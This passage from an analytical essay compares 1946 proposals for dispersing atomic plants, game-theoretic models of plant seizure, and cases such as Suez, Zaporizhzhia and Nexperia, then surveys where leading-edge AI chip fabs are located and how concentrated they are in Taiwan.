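If one bomb is enough to change the outcome, the seizer needs only three months. The other four can pool enough material for a bomb in about a week and need the same two months to build it, so they have about three weeks to decide. In general they can wait three-quarters of a month for every bomb that counts:

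decision time = *N* − *N*/4 = 3*N*/4 months,

where *N* is the number of bombs needed. For three bombs this gives a little over two months.

A country that seized a plant might not need its first bomb to win the whole war, only to destroy the plant that was about to produce its rival's bomb. That possibility could undermine Baruch's assumption that nobody would start a war with a single bomb, though he may well have been right about great powers in 1946, when bombers had to get through and a bomb could destroy one city or one factory.

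When only one rival responds, having an equal plant does not protect it if it starts late. A rival that seizes its own plant a month after the aggressor gets its first bomb a month later, and for that month only the aggressor has one.

### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

Twenty-five years before Schelling's essay, the American writer Jonathan Schell had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. In *The Abolition* (1984), he accepted that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. He proposed that governments destroy the weapons by agreement but keep the capacity to rebuild them. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory", because a state that broke the agreement and attacked would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate.

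Schell argued that deterrence depends more on the certainty of retaliation than on its speed. A government that expects to lose its cities in two months has little more reason to attack than one that expects to lose them in an hour. He also proposed inspections to make cheating harder, and defences that could cope with the small arsenal a cheat might hide.

The victim is most vulnerable between the attack and its reply, because it can retaliate only if its factories and the people who run them survive, and Schelling expected the attacker to aim at these first. Schell's argument is therefore strongest if the capacity to rebuild is hard to destroy or if defences can stop the first few weapons, while Schelling's is strongest if a few weapons can decide the war before the other side has any.

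The 1946 plan was an early form of what Schell proposed, since it too relied on plants in one country to deter rearmament in another. Schell's governments would run their own facilities, so preparations to rearm might look like ordinary maintenance or a drill. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would run the plants, and a government would have to seize one before it could begin to rearm. That danger signal would remove some of the uncertainty in Schelling's crisis, but it would also let every other host know that the race had started.

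In the 1990s the American analyst Michael Mazarr proposed a halfway position called virtual nuclear arsenals. The nuclear powers would take their weapons apart and store the components separately under monitoring. They could reassemble the weapons if they had to, but none would be ready for immediate use. Mazarr hoped this would preserve deterrence and lower the risk of accidental or hasty use. It would also have made a race to rearm much shorter than the one the consultants had in mind, because a state with finished components does not have to make any fissile material.

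In *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that if the major powers got on well enough to disarm safely, they would be in little danger from one another's existing weapons. If relations later went bad, disarmed states might race to rearm and could end up less safe than if they had kept their weapons. This is a serious problem for any scheme meant to survive a collapse of trust, as the 1946 plan was. It is a weaker objection to dispersing plants when states have no secure deterrent to give up.

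The 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan offers a little evidence. Both countries were thought to be able to assemble nuclear weapons, neither had openly deployed any, and they did not go to war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995), Devin Hagerty concluded that each side's knowledge of the other's capability helped to restrain it. That supports Schell, but it is one crisis, and others who have studied it doubt that either government was close to war.

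### A game of seizure

Schelling and Schell disagree mostly about how much a state gains by moving first. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why the size of that gain matters so much. Two states each host a plant and must decide whether to seize it or wait, without knowing what the other will do.

| A state's own payoff | The other waits | The other seizes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 3 | 0 |
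| It seizes | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Both countries do well if both wait, and badly if both seize the plants and start an arms race. A country does worst if it waits while the other seizes. The dispute is over how well a country does if it alone seizes.

If seizing alone is worth 4, a state does better by seizing, whatever it expects the other to do. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the other seizes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states seize and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Good intentions and better communication do not help, because even a state that is sure the other will wait gains by seizing.

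If seizing alone pays 2, neither state wants to seize when it expects the other to wait. But it still wants to seize if it expects the other to, because 1 is better than 0. Its choice depends on *p*, the chance it gives to the other state seizing. Waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and seizing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Waiting is better as long as

3 − 3*p* > 2 − *p*,

which means *p* below one half.

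A state can pass that mark without believing that its rival is probably hostile. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that the other government is aggressive and will seize the plants regardless. That alone would not justify seizing them. But if a peaceful government also has a 30 percent chance of seizing them out of fear, the total chance of seizure is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 percent, and waiting is no longer the better choice. The other state can reason the same way, which gives each more cause to fear the other.

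If *T* is the payoff for seizing alone, the general limit on *p* is (3 − *T*)/(4 − *T*) for any *T* below 3:

| Payoff for seizing alone | Waiting is best while the chance that the other seizes is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 33% |
| 2.9 | 9% |
| 3 or more | Never |

Reducing the reward for a lone seizure from 4 to 2.9 would technically end the prisoner's dilemma, but if one side suspected even a 10 percent chance that the other would seize its plants, that would still set off a race. A balance of plants therefore has to do much more than make seizure slightly unprofitable.

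The payoff for waiting while the other state seizes also matters. If a state that responds late gets 0.5 instead of 0, and seizing alone still yields 2, the limit rises from one half to two-thirds. If it gets 1, the same as if it had seized at the start, waiting is better whenever there is any chance that the other will wait. The consultants were aiming for something close to this when they said that a seizure need not leave other nations at a disadvantage.

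### What changes the payoffs

A country with a smaller share of the world's plants gains less by seizing them, and having more plants elsewhere makes a late response less harmful. Both effects depend on other host countries getting involved. If two hosts quarrel and the others stay out, each has half of the pair's combined capacity, however many plants there are in the rest of the world.

If a seized plant produces slowly, the other side has time to catch up before the lead becomes useful. Seizing stocks of finished material removes that delay, which is why the United Nations scientists ranked them as the most dangerous thing to seize.

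A plant that an enemy can easily destroy increases the reward for striking first and the danger of waiting. The plants of 1946 were poorly suited to a stable balance because they were too big to hide. The main diffusion building at Oak Ridge was half a mile long and covered 60 acres, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the Hanford site took up 600 square miles. Spreading such plants across countries does not protect any one country's plant, and a host with only one can lose its whole capacity in a single raid.

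Several smaller plants in each country would be harder to disable. But the same scientists warned that a state might split a secret plant into smaller units to make it harder to find. If the Authority had developed small, robust plants to survive an attack, the design would also have suited a state that wanted to cheat by building plants in secret.

A plant that needs supplies from abroad is worth less to a country that seizes it. A production reactor stops being useful when its uranium runs out, so the Authority could have made seizure less rewarding by keeping ore and reactors in different countries. But a country with a large store of ore, or a mine of its own, could have kept a seized reactor running.

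Punishment makes seizure less attractive only as far as the seizer expects it. Suppose seizing alone is worth 4, waiting is worth 3, and other states impose a penalty of 2 on a lone seizer. The expected value of seizing falls below that of waiting only if the seizer thinks the penalty is more likely than not. Even a certain penalty leaves seizing worth 2, and a fearful state may still seize at that value. This reasoning supports Baruch's insistence on automatic punishment and Hancock's worry that governments would hesitate.

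The benefits of leaving the plants alone also matter. If electricity from the Authority's reactors raised the payoff for mutual waiting from 3 to 4, and the payoff for seizing alone stayed at 2, the limit on *p* would rise from one half to two-thirds. The board wanted to give host countries the power and heat from the reactors, and doing so may therefore have had some security value, provided a government could not seize the plant and keep the electricity.

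Finally, the advantage of being first depends on what the product can do to the other side's plants. Schelling's race is so dangerous because an early bomb can stop a rival from ever finishing its own. AI chips can't directly stop a rival's production. A state that seized a fab and got it running first would still need missiles, sabotage or perhaps cyberattacks to stop other fabs, and it may have had those before the seizure.

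## What happened when states seized plants that others owned or depended on?

The Authority never had any plants, but states have taken over many plants that foreigners owned or relied on. The 1946 consultants' reasoning suggests four questions about each takeover. Did other states see it at once? Did they consider it hostile? Could plants elsewhere make up for what they lost? Did the state that took the plant get useful output from it, and how soon?

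### The Suez Canal Company

In 1956 western Europe depended on the Suez Canal for much of its oil. The Suez Canal Company had its head office in Paris, the British government owned about 44 percent of it, and its concession from Egypt ran until 1968. On 26 July 1956, a week after the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, President Gamal Abdel Nasser told a crowd in Alexandria that Egypt was nationalising the company. The name of the canal's builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps, was a codeword in the speech for Egyptian teams listening on the radio, who moved into the company's offices while Nasser was still speaking.

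The news was public within hours, but governments disagreed about how serious it was. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, thought a hostile ruler was gaining control of Europe's oil, and he and the French government began planning for war. President Eisenhower did not think the takeover justified force. Eden's own cabinet accepted the next day that, on a narrow legal view, Nasser had only bought out the shareholders, whom he had promised to compensate. Nasser also kept the canal open, including to British ships that still paid their tolls to the old company.

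Most of the company's foreign pilots walked out in mid-September, but Egypt had kept its own pilots and hired others abroad, and the convoys kept moving. The British and French governments had expected traffic to break down after the walkout. In the terms of the 1946 plan, the warning time was close to zero, because Egypt had a working canal from the first day and could hire the skills it lacked.

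The real loss of supply came when the owners tried to reverse the seizure. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, and British and French aircraft began bombing two days later. Egypt sank ships in the Suez Canal, which stayed closed until the following April. There was no other canal to use, so tankers went round Africa, Europe bought more oil from the Americas, and Britain rationed petrol. American financial pressure then helped force Britain to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and in 1958 agreed to compensate the shareholders.

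Hancock had worried in 1946 that governments would see a violation and do nothing. When Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, Britain and France acted within about three months, but the United States, their most important ally, thought they had misjudged the situation. They did not get the canal back, and for five months they could not use it.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine was a conquest, not a seizure by the host country. The plant has six reactors, more than any other in Europe, and supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. Russian troops attacked it on the night of 3 March 2022, and people around the world watched the fighting live through the plant's security camera.

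Few seizures have been so visible or so easy to interpret, but the invasion was already in its second week, so other governments learned nothing new about Russia's intentions from the capture. The consultants had valued a seizure as a warning because it would come before a war. When an army takes a plant during a war, any useful warning has to come from earlier signs, such as troops massing at a border.

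Russia got very little electricity from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after seizing it. Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors under Russian guard for six months, still mostly for the Ukrainian grid, and the last reactor stopped generating in September 2022. President Putin declared the plant Russian federal property that October, but none of the reactors had resumed supplying the grid by the end of 2025.

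Russia had the expertise to run the plant, since the reactors are a Soviet design and it builds and runs the same type at home. But the plant stood on the front line, many of its trained staff left, and shelling repeatedly cut its power lines. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water. In autumn 2025 the plant went about a month without outside electricity and relied on diesel generators to cool its fuel.

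Ukraine made up part of the loss with its three other nuclear plants and with imports, after its grid joined the European one in March 2022. Russian strikes on power stations and substations made the rest much harder to replace. Russia did gain something to bargain with. An American peace proposal of November 2025 would have restarted the plant and split its electricity equally between the two countries.

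### Nexperia and its two halves

The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, comes closest to the problem of AI chip plants, although its chips are among the least advanced. They do jobs such as working a car's wipers and windows. Nexperia grew out of the electronics company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion parts a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025).

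Nexperia's wafers came from factories in Hamburg and Manchester, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them up, packaged the chips and tested them. Before the dispute, a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 percent of shipments, the head of the Chinese business says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. By the share measure introduced earlier, that is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 times what all the other sites shipped together. If Dongguan had stopped, the other sites would have had to more than triple their output to replace it.

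### How each side took control of its half

Nexperia had been negotiating with the Dutch economics ministry since 2023 over how to protect its know-how and keep the company Dutch in character, according to the law firm CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed, according to court papers reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. This covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, which Zhang also controlled, was blacklisted.

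The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used before. For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without approval. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans accused Zhang of improperly moving technology, money and production capacity from Nexperia to a foreign company.

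Some of Nexperia's directors went to court separately. By 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, had suspended Zhang and put an independent administrator in charge of almost all the shares. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Wingtech's holding company still owns those shares, and the minister's order played no part in the ruling.

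China's Ministry of Commerce did not accept these distinctions. It called the order "improper interference" and said the court had deprived a Chinese company of its shares. On 4 October, according to Nexperia's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025), the ministry restricted exports of parts that Nexperia and its subcontractors made in China. The Dutch government did not announce its order until 12 October. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) dates the Chinese ban two days after that announcement, but if Nexperia's date is right, China retaliated before the order was public.

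The 1946 consultants wanted a danger signal that no host country could dismiss as an administrative dispute. The Dutch case was such a dispute, since no soldiers arrived, the legal owner stayed the same, and the Dutch government said the measure was not aimed at any country. The Chinese government still considered it a seizure.

Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen then lost control of the Chinese half of the business. It accused the Chinese units of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating company seals and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. On 26 October it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, though it said it was still selling them directly to customers. The split left the Dutch side without its main packaging plant and that plant without its usual wafers.

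### What it did to carmakers

Carmakers began running short of parts within weeks. Honda halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one on 28 October, according to Bloomberg News' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025). Volkswagen had enough parts for about another week at its German plants, and Nissan had enough to last into early November. The European manufacturers' association warned that factories could be days from stopping. Toyota reported only limited effects.

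In November the parts maker Bosch cut hours or put staff on leave at two German plants and one in Portugal. Chiang's figures for each site, in *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers*, add up to about 3,500 affected workers out of 7,100. SemiMedia reported that Honda expected chip shortages to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen and its North American sales by 110,000 units in the year to March 2026. These losses were large for a missing part that does something as simple as opening a window, and they fell mostly on companies that had no say in who ran Nexperia.

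The damage pushed governments towards a truce. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and two days later China said it would consider exemptions from its export ban. By 9 November it had granted them for civilian uses (Baptista, 2025, *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use*). Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after making it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents this as a response to Chinese goodwill, while Taylor Wessing suspect that pressure from the car industry contributed. The wider bargain between Washington and Beijing must also have helped, so the truce does not clearly show that dependence on each other's plants makes governments back down.

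### A company in two parts, a year later

Nexperia remained divided after the order was suspended. The court's measures stayed in force, and wafer shipments to Dongguan had still not returned to normal. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into the company and kept Zhang suspended. It described a rift between the Chinese divisions and the European and Southeast Asian ones that had severely disrupted production.

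Each side began building the half of the production process it had lost. In early November 2025 the Chinese unit had assured customers that it had found new wafer suppliers and could deliver steadily "through the end of the year and beyond", according to CCPIT's *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (2025). That was optimistic. After China had begun granting export exemptions, a reporter asked MOFCOM about low wafer stocks in Dongguan that were starting to leave carmakers short. Head office had estimated in mid-November that the Chinese units had enough wafers for several months, and said the units would be responsible if they failed to deliver.

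Chinese-made replacement wafers reached risk production, the first runs before a process is fully proven, only in July and August 2026. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the Chinese unit's top executive announced mass production at a product launch in Shanghai that August. The announcement came about ten months after head office stopped supplying wafers. The head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global in September that its three main product lines would have a complete supply chain inside China by the end of the year.

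Nexperia's Dutch side expanded packaging in Malaysia, the Philippines and at outside contractors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3 percent on the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was still about 24 percent below its 2025 quarterly average of $510 million, based on revenue of $2.04 billion for the year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reported that the company also booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, the year it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries.

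Customers were still short of chips in November 2026, when Nexperia described itself as "totally oversubscribed". By then the split was not the only reason. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the shortage to suppliers moving capacity to AI data centres.

Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia, and a court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia has sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no force in China.

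The court-appointed officials who run Nexperia may now look for outside investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while investors take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to divide the company. But they also say that Wingtech already controls the Chinese units, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), so in practice the company has largely been split already.

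Mutual dependence did not prevent the takeovers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that splitting a production chain between rivals will keep them from seizing parts of it. Dependence made the takeovers expensive and probably hastened the truce, but it also gave each side a reason to become independent of the other, and within about a year both were well on the way. Next time, a threat to withhold wafers or packaging will be less effective. However, the parts were simple enough for Chinese factories to learn to make in months, and leading-edge chips are far harder to replace.

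### A plant for Iran that nobody built

Negotiators over Iran's nuclear programme have argued in advance about the risk of the host country seizing a plant. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and Iran has long insisted on its right to run them. From 2006 Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that a partnership of governments, including Iran, take over all enrichment in the country. Iran would lease its equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else.

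The obvious objection was that Iran could let the partners build a better plant and then expel them. Like Lilienthal's board, Forden and Thomson wanted foreign staff on site around the clock so that a takeover would be obvious at once. They also wanted to reduce what Iran could gain from a seizure. Advanced foreign centrifuges would arrive as sealed "black boxes" that Iranian engineers could not open and copy, with a means of disabling them if the government seized the plant. The board's plan had nothing like this, and a disabling device, unlike a balance of plants across countries, works even if there is only one plant.

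But it would not have disabled Iran's own centrifuges, erased its engineers' knowledge of how to build more, or affected uranium the plant had already enriched. By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. With a stockpile like that, the warning time would be short whoever owned the centrifuges.

The idea of a shared plant came back in the talks that the United States and Iran began in April 2025, with Oman mediating. This time the partners would have been mainly Iran's neighbours, and the two sides disagreed over where the plant would stand. Iranian officials said they could consider a regional consortium if it enriched uranium on Iranian soil, while American officials insisted publicly that there be no enrichment in Iran. Press reports mentioned an island in the Gulf as a possible compromise. The two sides had not settled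 the matter when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and nine days later the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

Lilienthal's board judged any plan by where it would leave each state if the plan broke down, and both positions make sense by that test. If the plant were in Iran, a breakdown would leave Iran holding it, but if it were abroad, Iran would own shares in a plant it could not reach. Iran had been in that second position before. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and after the 1979 revolution Iran never received enriched uranium from it. A single shared plant has to be in one country, and the states outside that country bear the risk. The 1946 plan tried to avoid this by building several plants in different countries.

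### The takeovers compared

Nobody built the Iranian plant, so the four questions cannot be answered for it. Nexperia has two rows because each side took control of a different half of the company.

| Takeover | Visible at once? | Read as hostile? | Did holdings elsewhere make up the loss? | Useful output for the seizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal Company, 1956 | Yes | By Britain and France, but the United States opposed force | No other canal; longer routes and rationing after it closed | Yes, from the first day until the war closed it |
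| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | Yes | Yes, but the war had already begun | Partly, through other plants and imports | Almost none, though it gave Russia something to bargain with |
| Nexperia, Dutch intervention, 2025 | Not to the public for 12 days | By China; the Dutch denied it | Not at first; Chinese replacement wafers took about ten months | Wafer production went on, but without the main packaging plant |
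| Nexperia, loss of the Chinese units, 2025 | Partly; it happened over several weeks | By Nexperia's head office, which blamed local managers and Wingtech | Partly, as packaging grew in Southeast Asia during 2026 | Limited until replacement wafers arrived |

These few well-known cases differ in kind, and none involved an authority that owned plants balanced across several countries, so they cannot show whether such a balance would deter a seizure. They are evidence against the consultants' hope that a seizure, being visible, would make the seizer's intent clear. Governments agreed most readily about intent at Zaporizhzhia, but by then knowing it was no longer useful as a warning.

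How much a state gained by seizing a plant depended largely on what the plant needed from outside. Egypt could hire pilots, but Russia could not easily replace a reservoir or move the front line. Customers suffered in every case, including some where the state that seized the plant gained almost nothing. The 1946 plan did little to address this harm because few people then depended on deliveries of plutonium.

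Nexperia also had plants in several countries, but each did only part of the work. The board behind the 1946 atomic plan wanted each major host to have a plant that could do the same job as the one a rival might seize. If a company puts one step in each country, any host can stop production for everyone, and no host can replace what the others withhold.

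## Where do leading-edge chip plants stand today, and how unequal is the spread?

An AI chip, like a Nexperia chip, passes through several countries before it is ready to use, and most AI processors are still made in Taiwan. Companies are also building leading-edge fabs in the United States and Japan, but they announce these plants years before the plants produce chips. The table shows the status of leading-edge fabs in early December 2026.

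| Where | In volume production | Under construction or fitting out | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (TSMC) | 5, 3 and 2 nm | A 3 nm fab in Tainan, for early 2027; an A14 fab in Taichung, for 2028 | Another 3 nm fab in Tainan, for early 2028, and others |
| Arizona (TSMC) | Fab 1: 4 nm | Fab 2: 3 nm, for the second half of 2027; fab 3: 2 nm and A16, by the end of the decade; fabs 4 and 5 and a packaging plant, no firm dates | Fab 6 and several more fabs and packaging plants |
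| Arizona (Intel) | 18A, roughly 2 nm | | |
| South Korea (Samsung) | 3 and 2 nm | | |
| Texas (Samsung) | Older processes only | Taylor, originally due in 2024 | |
| Japan | Older processes only | TSMC's second Kumamoto fab: 3 nm, for 2028; Rapidus in Hokkaido: 2 nm, for 2027 | |
| Germany (TSMC and partners) | None | Dresden: older processes only | |
| China (SMIC and firms tied to Huawei) | Roughly 7 nm and slightly finer, without EUV | More of the same | |

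Most of the TSMC dates come from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call, and from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), a building-by-building account of the Phoenix site. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* puts the cost of the Taichung plant at $48.5 billion.

TSMC still makes all its 3- and 2-nanometre wafers in Taiwan. Those two processes brought in 41 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Its working fab in Japan makes image sensors, and the one in Dresden will supply carmakers and industry. These two fabs do spread some of TSMC's production across countries, but neither could make an AI processor.

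Samsung and Intel had 2-nanometre products on sale in early 2026, before any TSMC customer did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. Intel had put its 18A process into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, as SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reported. But both companies make far fewer leading-edge wafers than TSMC, whose monthly target for 3 nanometres alone is 165,000, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC.

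Intel is also a partial exception to the rule that private companies own these plants. In August 2025 the United States government agreed to convert its subsidies to Intel into a 9.9 percent stake, which would make it the largest shareholder. The government can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

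SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. It prints its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Sales figures can hide this handicap because most of what SMIC sells is older chips. Focus Taiwan ranks it third among the world's foundries in 2025, with 5.3 percent of revenue, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that it was closing in on Samsung in the second quarter of 2026. Firms tied to Huawei have been building more fabs around Shenzhen, but they publish too little for a reliable estimate of their share.

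Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government funding, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025. It has never run a commercial fab, so it may miss its 2027 target.

### What TSMC has built in Arizona

Fab 1 has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026.

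Fab 2 better shows how long these projects take. TSMC announced it in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed the start by at least a year, partly because it was unsure of its federal subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Workers finished the structure in 2025, and TSMC is now installing the machines. Its official target for 3-nanometre production is the second half of 2027, which it narrowed in October to the third quarter.

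Samsung announced its plant in Taylor in November 2021 with a planned 2024 start, then moved the date to 2025 and later to 2026. A fab that has only broken ground is therefore probably at least four or five years from useful output.

TSMC broke ground on fab 5 on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date. At the ceremony, its chairman, C. C. Wei, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this raised the total to $365 billion. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported the money as new. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, and that the total was still $265 billion (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House repeated the $365 billion figure.

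TSMC's figure is almost certainly right. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the same total in July, made up of an original $65 billion, $100 billion added in March 2025, and another $100 billion added in July 2026.

Even the $265 billion is partly an intention. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Wei when the company would spend it, and he replied that the schedule depended on the market. Asked how many more fabs it would pay for, he said "Many", and then "four or more", counting packaging plants. Tax law may also have influenced the date of the ceremony, because a 35 percent American credit for fabs applies only to projects that start construction before 31 December 2026.

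If TSMC builds everything it has announced, Arizona will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, according to the City of Phoenix. If the other 70 percent is in Taiwan, the share measure introduced earlier, *s*/(1 − *s*), will be 2.3 for Taiwan. TSMC now has no such capacity outside Taiwan, so *s* is 1 and the measure is infinite. The change will be slow, since even the smaller $165 billion plan had a construction timetable running past 2030, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

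TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. It is considering a site in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a plant that Elon Musk wants to build. Wei left open who might own such a fab, but said TSMC would have to run it.

### The rule that keeps new processes in Taiwan

Taiwan's government limits which processes TSMC may take abroad. It used to expect foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. In late 2025 officials described a stricter "N-2" standard, under which a fab abroad may use only processes at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan. Earlier that year the legislature had amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation, giving the government firmer legal grounds to refuse large investments abroad or attach conditions to them.

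How much this delays Arizona depends on what officials count as a generation. When fab 2 starts making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, Taiwan will have been making 2-nanometre chips for almost two years. Fab 2 will be two generations behind if A16 is also in production by then and counts as its own generation, but only one behind if A16 counts as a version of the 2-nanometre process, which it closely resembles.

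Fab 3 will raise the same difficulty. TSMC wants to make 2-nanometre and A16 chips there by the end of the decade. It expects to start A14 in Taiwan in 2028, followed by two extensions, A13 and A12, in 2029. An official could easily approve fab 3 by counting every label as a generation, but would find it only one generation behind if counting just the main families. The rule therefore leaves the government a good deal of discretion. TSMC also lists A14 for Phoenix, without a date.

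The rule restricts processes by age and doesn't cap volume, so TSMC could in principle build more 3-nanometre capacity in Arizona than in Taiwan and still comply. But the newest process would always be in one place, and companies need years to close such a gap. TSMC says that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

### Why estimates of Taiwan's share differ so much

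Published estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip production range from 45 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because they differ on what to count. Journalists often use the higher figure. BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* applies it to "high-end" manufacturing without saying which processes that covers.

Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity depends on which processes count as advanced. Van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, reported that the research firm TrendForce put the share at 68 percent for processes at 16/14 nanometres and below in 2023, but at 80 percent for those that use EUV. The lower figure includes 14-nanometre fabs, though nobody would use one to make a new AI processor.

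Estimates also depend on which companies' fabs are counted. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes companies such as Intel that mainly make their own chips, whereas TrendForce concentrates on foundries. The OECD lists 48 fabs worldwide for logic below 20 nanometres, averaging 72,000 wafers a month each, which implies a total of about 3.5 million. It gives Taiwan 1.55 million, or roughly 45 percent of that total, the United States 0.84 million (24 percent) and China 0.39 million (11 percent). These figures convert all wafers to the older 8-inch size.

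Revenue shares give more weight to companies that make expensive wafers. TSMC alone took 70.4 percent of foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, but all the foundries in Taiwan had only 46 percent of the world's foundry capacity in 2023. China had 26 percent and the United States 6, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. Revenue shares also depend on how the market is defined. Zeng expects TSMC to have 44 percent of IDC's "Foundry 2.0" market in 2026, a lower share because that market includes much more than contract chipmaking.

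Companies' market shares are a poor guide to which governments could seize which plants. TSMC's sales include chips made in Arizona, where the US government could seize its facilities, and in Nanjing, where the Chinese government could do the same.

Many of the figures in circulation are old forecasts. In 2023 TrendForce expected Taiwan's advanced share to fall to 66 percent in 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and later to 60 percent in 2027. It now expects the United States to have about 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2030, SemiMedia reported. If companies complete every planned fab on the OECD's list, the United States would have about 29 percent of capacity below 20 nanometres and Taiwan about 40 percent.

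For AI processors, the 80 percent estimate for EUV processes is the most useful of these, because it measures capacity by location and excludes fabs that could not make the chips. The estimate is three years old, and since then Intel and TSMC have opened leading-edge fabs in Arizona, while TSMC has added a great deal of 3- and 2-nanometre capacity in Taiwan. The true share could plausibly be 70 or 90 percent, and the measure rises from 2.3 at 70 percent to 4 at 80 percent and 9 at 90 percent.

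### Packaging, memory and lithography

TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the world's CoWoS-type packaging, and it does this work in Taiwan. According to SemiMedia, IDC expected TSMC's capacity for this packaging to grow by 72 percent in 2026, to more than 1.1 million wafers a year, and still fall short of demand.

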